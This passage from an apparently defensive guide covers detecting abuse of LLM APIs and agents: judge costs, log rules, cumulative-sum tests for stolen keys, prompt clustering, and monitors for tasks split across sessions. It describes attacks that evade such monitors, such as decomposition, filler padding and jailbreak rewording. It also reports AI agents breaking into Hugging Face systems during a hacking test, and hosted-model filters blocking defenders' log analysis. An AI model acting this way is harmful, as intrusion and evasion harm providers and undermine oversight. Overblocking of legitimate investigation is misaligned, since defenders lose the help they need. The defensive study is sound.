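The strongest argument for using a judge is that it can evaluate the user's request, the tool return and the agent's next action together. Unlike pattern matching, it can determine whether sending a file was part of the task, provided it has the whole session and its question covers that point.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates the judge's cost as input tokens times the input price plus output tokens times the output price, multiplied by the number of answers if the defender averages several. The parcel session contains 6,650 tokens of distinct text. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a judge that reads it once and writes a 100-token verdict costs 2.1 cents, compared with 3.1 cents for the session itself. If the judge rereads the whole history before every action, its cost grows quadratically, as the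 agent's does.

Checking a million log entries of 1,000 tokens each, with a 50-token verdict on each, would cost $3,750 at those prices. Jev charges $0.042 per million input tokens, so the same entries would cost $42. But in a moderation test in *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Jev flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the LLM judges. At the speeds given in Nova-Hunting's *Nova-tracer Skill*, one machine would take about 17 minutes to check a million entries with keyword patterns and about 14 hours with similarity checks.

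An attacker can also make the judge more expensive to run. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that planted text could make judges use 13 to 63 times as many tokens.

### Judges that refuse to read the log

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used other agents to analyze the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models sold through APIs, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

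The team switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model, and ran it on its own machines. With it, the team reconstructed the timeline and identified the affected credentials in hours, work that Hugging Face says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

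Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability, with some of their refusals reduced. It then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved security teams fewer restrictions. A company that applies during an attack may lose time waiting for approval.

When a hosted model routinely scans logs for jailbreaks, the provider's filters can block the scan because the logged attempts contain the kind of requests they are meant to stop. A blocked request returns no verdict, so a script that treats a missing verdict as "no attack found" would mark some of the worst entries as safe. The script should put blocked entries in a separate queue for a person or a self-hosted model to review.

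### Rules as a filter for judges

Defenders can reduce the cost of a judge by sending it only the entries that a cheaper method flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to object detection in images, where a simple check rejects most cases and a more complex one examines the rest. According to *Exstill* (2026), Google DeepMind does this for Gemini with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The probe passes about 8% of traffic to a full model, and the two together do better than the full model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, so a company that buys access through an API needs text rules or a separate classifier instead.

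In *Detecting GenAI Threats at Scale with YARA-Like Semantic Rules*, Nabeel (2026) of Palo Alto Networks used rules for the cheap step and reported savings of nearly 99% compared with sending every web page to an LLM.

A filter can produce savings like these while missing most attacks. If the 174 patterns in HackerNoon's example screened the million log entries, nearly all of them harmless, they would pass about 36,000 to the judge, cutting the cost from $3,750 to $135, but they would miss about 91% of the jailbreaks. Anthropic avoided this by making its cheap first step oversensitive. In an earlier version of the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, that step flagged nearly all known attacks and sent about 10% of traffic to a better classifier, which made the final decision.

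Making a weak filter more sensitive is not enough to fix it. Lan and colleagues found that each of their cheap detectors had to pass at least 91.8% of texts to GPT-5.5 before the two together missed no more than 1% of attacks. At that point they also wrongly blocked more than 40% of the harmless texts. Attacks made up 88% of the test data, so the share passed on would be different in ordinary traffic, but the cause would remain. Prompt Guard 2 gave many of the attacks it missed a score close to zero, so it could have caught them only by passing nearly everything to GPT-5.5.

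A company can also filter text by its source instead of its content, because an attacker can reword an instruction but still has to insert it through a field that outsiders can write to. The shop could have a judge read every product name, web page and customer document that enters a prompt, and skip the shipping codes that its own software generates. The judge could also read any session in which the agent contacted a new destination.

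## Building a rule set that works across many log entries

A company needs more than one search to catch these abuses, because the traces are in different logs and some take days to build up. Each row of the table lists one pattern, the fields that reveal it, an innocent activity that leaves similar traces, and a first response.

| Abuse | Log fields | Innocent lookalike | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
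| Testing a stolen key | Audit log: new address or client program, refused or tiny calls | Developer trying a new model | Ask the key's owner, and replace the key if nobody recognises the calls |
| Heavy use of a stolen key | Audit log: address and region; usage records: spending and models per key | Product launch, move to new servers | Pause the key, then replace it |
| Slow theft | Usage records: running total per key; calls missing from the application's own log | Steady growth in customers | Trace the extra calls to a job or person |
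| Switching on models or switching off logs | Audit log: changes to settings | Planned maintenance | Check with the administrator at once |
| Padded tool returns | Usage records: growth in input between calls | Agent opening a large file | Stop the session and disable the tool |
| Tool loops | Application's log: calls since a person's last message, returns to the same tool | Long evaluation | Stop the session and inspect the tool |
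| Inflated reasoning | Usage records: reasoning and output tokens per call | Hard question | Check the documents the model read |
| Free use of an application's chatbot | Usage records: tokens per customer; content log: topic | Talkative customer | Limit that customer |
| Jailbreak attempts | Content log: refusals followed by rewordings | Harmless question that the model wrongly refused | Review the user's last messages |
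| Prompt injection | Content log: tool returns, unrelated tool calls, new destinations | Agent paying an attached bill | Block the action and leave the user's account open |
| Harmful task split into harmless parts | Content log: answers collected over many sessions | Student or security professional | Have a person read the history |
| Relays and distillation | Payment details, timing, near-identical prompts | Popular app, university | Review the accounts as a group |

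### Joining the logs

A rule that needs an address from the audit log and a cost from the usage record can't run until a program has joined the two. The request ID links entries for the same call. The joining program also has to convert token counts to one definition, since providers disagree about whether input includes cached text, and count a streamed call once even if the audit log has two entries for it. The session and customer IDs have to come from the application. For call 2 of the parcel query, the joined record might look like this:

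```
request ID:                   req-5512
session, customer:            parcel-0907, customer 3318
identity, address:            role/support-agent, 192.0.2.44
model:                        example-model-1
input tokens:                 5,100 (3,100 more than the last call)
output tokens:                150
cost:                         $0.0122
tool return just added:       order lookup
calls since person's message: 2
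text:                         stored separately
```

Entries that fail to join are worth a separate rule. The shop's software logs every call it makes, so a call that appears in the provider's audit log but not in the shop's came from somewhere else. If a thief has copied the key, all of the thief's calls will be among these unmatched entries. Some innocent calls will be too, such as a developer's quick test from a laptop or calls whose log entries arrive late. Waiting an hour before counting a call as unmatched and giving developers their own keys removes most of these.

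Some companies get only hourly totals from their provider, with no record of each call. They can still compare those totals with the spending their own applications account for. If the provider billed $15 for an hour and the applications account for $10, the other $5 is unexplained. This comparison works badly when several teams share a key and only some keep records, and it fails if the thief is running the victim's own agents, as METR's intruder did at first.

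### Units and baselines

Every rule adds up something over some unit, and a pattern that is obvious in one unit can be invisible in another.

| Unit | Baseline | Abuse that stands out | Abuse that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Usual prompt and answer size for that application | Inflated reasoning | Anything made of ordinary calls |
| Session | Percentiles of cost and of calls without a person | Padding, loops | Thousands of small sessions |
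| Key | Recent spending at the same hour of the week | Theft | Use spread over many keys |
| Account group | Usual number of accounts sharing a card, address or prompt | Relays, distillation | Accounts with nothing visible in common |

When many customers reach the model through one key, the shop also needs a baseline for each customer. It needs another for the whole cloud account, because a thief who keeps creating short-lived identities uses little under each one.

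A percentile is a better baseline for session cost than an average. Among the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median cost was 61 cents and the mean was $9.70, so a threshold based on the mean would reflect neither a typical session nor an unusual one. If one session in a hundred normally costs more than $178, the threshold can be $178, though the rule will then flag about one innocent session in a hundred.

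A rule should compare each key's usage with its usage at the same hour and weekday in recent weeks. The median of those hours works better than the average because one unusual day won't move it much. To keep stolen usage out of the baseline, the program that calculates it can leave out the latest week and any hours that somebody has confirmed as abuse. A new key has no history, so it has to use the baseline of similar keys.

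### A cumulative-sum test for slow theft

Suppose spending on a key is normally $10 an hour, with a standard deviation of $3. A common spike rule raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the baseline, which is $19. A thief who takes $5 an hour brings spending to $15, too low to trigger the alarm. Over three weeks, the length of the METR theft, the thief would take $2,520.

A cumulative-sum test adds up the excess from hour to hour. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture, traces the method to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on inspecting manufactured goods. Each hour, the program takes the spending, subtracts the baseline and a small allowance called the slack, and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum would go below zero, the program sets it back to zero. With a slack of $1.50 and an alarm at $15, the test is:

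```
sum = max(0, previous sum + this hour's spending − 10.00 − 1.50)
alarm if sum > 15
```

The sum falls by $1.50 in an ordinary $10 hour, so it is usually at or near zero. During the theft it rises by $3.50 an hour.

| Hour of theft | Spending | Sum | Spike rule ($19) | Cumulative sum ($15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | $3.50 | – | – |
| 2 | $15 | $7.00 | – | – |
| 3 | $15 | $10.50 | – | – |
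| 4 | $15 | $14.00 | – | – |
| 5 | $15 | $17.50 | – | Alarm |

By the time of the alarm, the thief has taken $25. The theft probably began in the hour after the sum was last at zero, so an analyst can check the audit log around that hour for a new address. The new hourly spending is about the baseline plus the slack plus the sum divided by the number of hours since it was last at zero, here 10 + 1.50 + 17.50/5 = $15.

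Real spending varies, so it wouldn't stay at exactly $15 an hour during the theft. If the variation follows a bell curve, about one hour in 11 would exceed $19 by chance, and the spike rule would take about 11 hours on average to notice the theft. The cumulative sum would take about five. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, compares the two methods at these settings (slack of half a spread, alarm at five spreads). For a rise of one spread, which is $3 an hour here, the cumulative sum needs 10.4 readings and the spike rule needs 43.9. For a rise of three spreads, the spike rule is slightly faster, at 2.0 readings against 2.6. Both sources describe running the two together.

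The slack determines what size of rise the test detects best. Bourazas sets it at half the rise the test is most meant to catch, so a slack of $1.50 suits a theft of $3 an hour. A thief taking $2 an hour adds 50 cents to the sum each hour and sets off the alarm after about 30 hours. A theft of less than $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, may never set it off. The quiet checks on Wiz's first stolen key cost far less than that.

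A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but slower detection. At these settings, the textbook's version, which watches for both rises and falls, gives a false alarm about every 465 readings. A version that watches only for rises would give one about every 930 hourly readings, or 39 days. That rate is manageable for one key, but a company with 1,000 keys would get about 26 false alarms a day.

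It would probably get more false alarms, because these figures assume that each hour is independent of the last. Agent jobs often run for several hours, so one busy hour tends to follow another. In Bourazas's example, a moderate correlation of this kind cut the time between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. The remedy is to predict each hour's spending from the hours before it and run the test on the prediction errors.

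After replacing a key, a company may want to know quickly whether the thief still has access. The textbook describes a head start for this, which begins the sum at half the alarm level. When the sum starts at $7.50, the same $5 theft sets off the alarm in the third hour, and false alarms become only about 8% more frequent.

### Why most alerts are false

If 100 of a million sessions are abusive, a rule that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 90 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its alerts are real. The rule isn't bad by the standards of the detectors in earlier sections. Most of its alerts are false because innocent sessions outnumber abusive ones by about 10,000 to 1.

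Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, was the first to analyze this problem for computer security. Axelsson imagined a small office producing a million audit records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson thought staff would soon learn to ignore such a system, even if they had time to check every alarm.

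Requiring two rules to match greatly reduces false positives if the rules are independent. If each rule matches 90% of abusive sessions and 1% of innocent ones, both will match 81% of the abusive sessions but only one in 10,000 of the innocent ones.

| Setup | Abusive sessions caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent rules | 81 | 100 | 45% |
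| Two rules, with 30% of false alerts in common | 81 | 3,000 | 2.6% |

Two rules' false alerts are rarely independent, because the same legitimate activity often triggers both. A long coding session has large prompts, many calls and a high bill, so rules on prompt size and number of calls will flag the same programmers. A product launch can bring new servers, a new model and a jump in spending on the same afternoon. If 30% of one rule's false alerts also trigger the other, the share of real attacks among alerts where both rules fire falls from 45% to under 3%.

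When an alert requires two rules to agree, their overlap on abusive sessions matters much less than their overlap on innocent ones. Two rules that each catch 90% of abusive sessions will both catch between 80% and 90% of them, but they can share anywhere from zero to 9,999 false alerts. A defender should therefore choose a second rule mainly for being triggered by different innocent sessions than the first, and only secondarily for its detection rate. To measure the overlap, a defender can run both rules over a month of logs and count the sessions that both flag. Two independent rules that each flag 1% of sessions would both flag about one session in 10,000.

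The numbers of real and false alerts also depend on whether a rule evaluates sessions or keys. If the 100 abusive sessions all came from two stolen keys in a company with 1,000 keys, a per-key rule with the same error rates would raise about 2 real alerts and 10 false ones.

### Adding up weak signals

Two rules can also match days apart. The stolen keys that Wiz traced showed little or no activity for days before heavy use began, so a system that deletes each day's signals overnight would have lost the record of the strange address by the time spending rose.

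Detection systems usually combine rules by keeping a score for each key or user that rises with every odd event and fades slowly. Rarer events should add more. Suppose a key is called from a new address on one day in 200, uses a new model on one day in 50, and sets off the cumulative-sum alarm on one day in 40 (all invented figures). If these events were unrelated, they would coincide by chance on one day in 400,000, or about once in 400 days across 1,000 keys. They are often related, so when one ordinary cause, such as a server move, could explain several of them, it's safer to count only the rarest.

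*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this kind of scoring on ordinary company logs. Each planted case consisted of three faint anomalies on the same person or service, a few hours apart, such as access outside working hours, an unfamiliar device and a rise in the volume of data read. Fixed signatures found 25% of the cases. A score weighted by rarity found 70%, with 30 false alarms a day. Behavioural baselines alone found 87%, but with hundreds of false alarms a day. With a limit of 10 false alarms a day, the rarity score found 37% of the cases and the signatures found none. That modest result is probably realistic for a small security team.

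Scores can also be added up over a group of accounts. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a platform where one weak sign of abuse matched more than 20,000 users in a day, only 16% of whom were abusers. The paper then counts how often the sign appeared among users linked to the same driver. Flagging only groups with far more matches than chance would produce raised the share of abusers among flagged users to 91% and dropped under 1% of the abusers.

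The same calculation works for model accounts. Suppose 5% of all accounts show some weak sign, so seeing it on a single account means almost nothing. If 40 accounts share a payment card, about 2 of them would show the sign by chance. If 20 do, the count is about 13 standard deviations above the expected number.

### Grouping near-identical prompts

A shared prompt can link accounts that share no card or address. A program can find shared prompts with little compute by removing the parts that vary, such as numbers, names and pasted documents, reducing the rest to a short fingerprint, and counting how many accounts have sent prompts with each fingerprint. This catches a template that a script fills in, but a small change of wording defeats it.

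Grouping by meaning is more robust. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this. A model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. An embedding model and a clustering program then group summaries with similar meanings. Another model gives each cluster a title and description, so an analyst can look for odd clusters without reading conversations. On about 19,500 invented chats with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category. A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

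Clio found a network of automated accounts that all asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke a rule. In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexual role-play. A third investigation found accounts that were reselling access. Tamkin and colleagues say that simple text matching would have missed several of these prompts.

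A cluster is only a lead, since thousands of people may use the same popular app. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts based on a cluster alone; authorised staff review it first. The method also misses rare events, such as one person making one dangerous request, because a single conversation doesn't form a cluster.

### Tasks split across sessions and accounts

Attackers can split some harmful tasks into parts that are harmless on their own, which researchers call a decomposition attack. Someone who wants a phishing kit might ask for a login page in one conversation and a password-reset email in another, then combine them offline. A rule that checks one session at a time misses this because neither session contains anything harmful to match.

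Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested nine models on two harmful tasks split into parts. The average success rate was 18.7% when the parts were in a single prompt, 26% when they were spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when they were sent in separate sessions. Splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

A monitor that *keeps state* stores information about a user between sessions. The simplest version stores only the latest prompts, but a user can push out earlier ones by asking harmless questions. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) instead kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, from histories of up to 400, and had a model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the chance of ranking a random harmful user above a random innocent one rose from 71% to 86%. Large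 amounts of harmless filler still raised the false positive rate considerably.

Magnet uses checklists, written by experts, of the components that each kind of attack needs. A model reads every session's answers and ticks off any component they contain. The ticks stay, so filler and repetition can't push them out, and the monitor flags a user who has collected enough components from one list.

| Monitor (Isak and Dressman) | Share of attackers flagged | Share of flags that were right |
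|---|---|---|
| Judges each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Checklist across sessions | 75.0% | about 95% |

The checklist's advantage over the 20 messages is small here, but it grew when the researchers flooded a history with 25 copies of one session's messages. In that test, the message-based monitor caught 43% of attackers and the checklist-based one caught 66%.

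Isak and Dressman tested the checklist on a balanced set of 336 cases. Their percentages fit 168 attackers and 168 others, with six of the others wrongly flagged, a false positive rate of 3.6%. Among a million users with 100 attackers, the checklist would flag about 75 attackers and 36,000 innocent people. A provider could use it to choose which users' histories to review, but not to close accounts. It also finds only attacks that someone has already written a list for.

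*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic uses summaries for similar work on the Claude feature that operates a computer by clicking and typing. A single request to click a button doesn't show whether it came from a tester or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. A model summarizes each exchange in a few hundred tokens, so hundreds of summaries fit in one prompt. The model then writes a report on the user's overall activity, grades the possible harm and cites the exchanges that support its assessment, which a person checks.

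Staff compared the summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. The summaries also revealed attempts to buy components for explosives, a problem nobody had listed in advance. Apart from known testers, though, the worst behaviour Anthropic found was a little advertising spam, so the method was tested on few serious cases.

A monitor needs to connect related events in its history as well as store them. *LEGION* (2026) tested AI agents as investigators of simulated security incidents. In slow cases, such as invoice fraud spread over weeks of ordinary-looking emails, the agents tended to notice the first suspicious event but fail to connect it to the later ones. They also struggled with thefts by people using valid credentials, where the only evidence is unusual volume, timing or choice of files. A theft with a copied API key looks much the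 same, so a company that gives such an agent its logs should also give it precalculated baselines and totals.

All these monitors assume that one user has one account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens without that assumption. Suppose three accounts each ask one harmless question. The answers may add up to something dangerous if one person runs all three accounts, but not if the accounts belong to three different students. The provider's log is identical in both cases, so no analysis of the log alone can distinguish them.

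The log still helps in one situation, when ordinary customers keep returning under the same accounts, because the provider can then be stricter with a new account that asks for something sensitive. Sun and colleagues proved that even this advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn from what gets blocked. They also tested ten policies on 91 tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same functions, allowing each policy to wrongly block at most 1% of those requests. Every policy either let the attacks through or blocked too many innocent requests.

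They think evidence from outside the requests would help, such as a reliable way to link identities, a barrier to creating new ones, or control over what people do with the answers. The first two are the sign-up checks that providers already use against relays, and they burden honest customers in the same way. A company whose employees all log in under their own names already has reliable links, so this result is a much bigger problem for a public service than for an internal one.

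### Choosing a response

When a score crosses its threshold, the right response depends on how often the alert is wrong and how fast losses are growing. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive when there are few intruders, and that ignoring alarms makes the detector worthless. It proposes policies that include a waiting time.

A rough calculation shows when an alert can wait until morning. Suppose an alert arrives at midnight, nobody will look at it until 8 a.m., and pausing the shop's agent until then would lose $2,000 in sales. The pause loses those sales even if the alert is false, so if 45% of such alerts are real, pausing is worthwhile only when a real theft would take more than 2,000 / 0.45, or about $4,400, by morning. A $5-an-hour theft would take only $40, but one at the Mexican startup's rate of $1,700 an hour would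 take $13,600, enough to justify pausing. With the single rule, whose alerts are real 0.9% of the time, the overnight theft would have to exceed about $220,000 to justify it.

Less disruptive actions require less evidence. A company can limit a key to its usual addresses, which disrupts nothing if the key is only ever used from them. It can also switch off the most expensive models or require a person to approve the next step. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes one such option, disabling the computer-use tool for accounts that show signs of misuse while leaving the rest of the service available. Replacing a key also causes little disruption if the application can load a new one without stopping, so it is worth setting that up before a key is stolen.

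Circuit breakers belong on the few quantities, such as total spending, where almost any innocent explanation would still justify a stop.

### Testing and updating the rules

A team can test a rule on last month's logs if the program goes through the entries in order and calculates each baseline only from earlier entries. For a test on October's logs, the threshold should come from September's, because a threshold chosen using October's logs can make the rule look better than it is.

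Estimating a rule's false positive rate takes a lot of innocent data. When a rule flags none of n innocent cases, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). One variant of Zhang and colleagues' growth rule flagged none of 1,050 ordinary runs, so its rate could be as high as 0.29%, or nearly 2,900 false alerts in a million innocent sessions. To support a claim that the rate is at most one in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 innocent sessions without a flag.

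Missed abuse is harder to measure because most companies have no recorded theft to test against, but they can simulate it. A script can add $5 an hour to a key's past spending from a random starting point, repeat this a few hundred times, and record how long the cumulative sum takes to detect the increase. For other patterns, the team can replay recorded attack sessions or have a colleague use one of the company's own keys from an unfamiliar address.

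The test should record when the rule fired as well as whether it did. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* does this with about 6,200 transcripts, counting a flag as timely only if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before it finishes the job. For a prompt injection, that window was typically two messages long. Monitors that judged the agent's actions separated injection attacks from innocent runs almost perfectly, while those that judged the content of the conversation did little better than chance. On split tasks, the action-based monitors also scored well on the ordinary measure, but all the monitors were poor at flagging at the right moment. The collection also includes 1,644 transcripts in which the agent refuses the harmful request. These help test for false alarms, because a rule that matches the request's wording will flag them even though the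 agent did nothing harmful.

Comparing two different detectors can reveal errors in either one. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a model's ratings of concern, cluster by cluster. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They had also missed explicit content when users asked for a translation of it.

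Rules also go out of date. A new model, price change, log format or agent can make an old threshold wrong, and what Elastic considered a long prompt in 2024 shows how quickly this can happen. It helps to run a revised rule beside the old one for a couple of weeks, without sending alerts from it, and compare what they flag. If analysts record why they closed each alert, the team can see which rules have produced 200 alerts and no abuse. The rule for deleted logging may go years without firing and still be worth keeping, provided a scheduled test shows that it works.

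### Keeping the text or deleting it

A company can detect seven of the twelve patterns in the table, from key testing to inflated reasoning, without storing prompts, but it mostly needs them for the other five. Without the text, it can't see a jailbreak attempt at all, and it can see an injection only through its effects. The text also lets an investigator find out afterwards what a thief wanted, which Permiso could not do for victims who had logged no prompts.

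Users have good reasons to want that text deleted. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and paste in contracts. An agent's tool returns can contain customer records or passwords, so the content log may be the most valuable thing an intruder could steal. Abuse is rare, so nearly everything a company stores to find it belongs to people who did nothing wrong. Some business customers buy the service only if the provider keeps no text, and Anthropic leaves organisations with such agreements out of its Clio runs. That protects them but can also hide abuse, since the virus-research relay in Anthropic's September report used a no-retention option.

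Summaries can leak private details even if the original logs are deleted. *CanaryBench* (2026) warns that summaries of conversation clusters can carry identifying details, especially if they quote the conversations. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio. They assumed an outsider who could add conversations and read the published summaries, and who already knew a target's age, sex and one symptom. The attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented target chats, and when it produced an answer, it was almost never wrong. Fewer chats were vulnerable when Clio analysed 100,000 at a time.

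Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In August 2026 it began letting some outside researchers run studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and reported that the outside auditors it hired could not re-identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who plants conversations. They think the main remaining protection is that an attacker would have to plant many conversations, possibly millions. Fake accounts have sent Claude millions of messages before, so this protection may be weaker than it seems.

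When Anthropic searches for abuse, it drops some of Clio's privacy steps, including the minimum cluster size, because it needs to trace the accounts. Privacy then depends on letting only a small number of authorised staff see the results, and Sumers and colleagues apply the same access rules to summaries as to the original text. Microsoft researchers, by contrast, didn't need to identify anybody in their study of Copilot chats. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), automatic filters removed phone numbers, email addresses and similar details before the researchers received the data, and they reported only totals covering more than 200 users.

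A company can get much of the benefit of both positions by keeping different records for different lengths of time. Audit entries and token counts contain little private text, and they are worth keeping for a year because abuse can be slow. Permiso's decoy key was quiet for about 40 days between its first visitors and its heavy use, so a 30-day log would have lost the beginning. Prompts can be deleted after a few weeks, except for sessions that a rule has flagged, which an investigator may need for longer. Before deleting the text, a program can save the names of the tools called, the detectors' scores and a fingerprint of each prompt template. The fingerprint should depend on a secret key, because otherwise anyone who obtained the records could test guesses against it. The company can no longer search the deleted prompts for an attack it learns about later, but for a shop that handles parcel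 queries that seems an acceptable loss.
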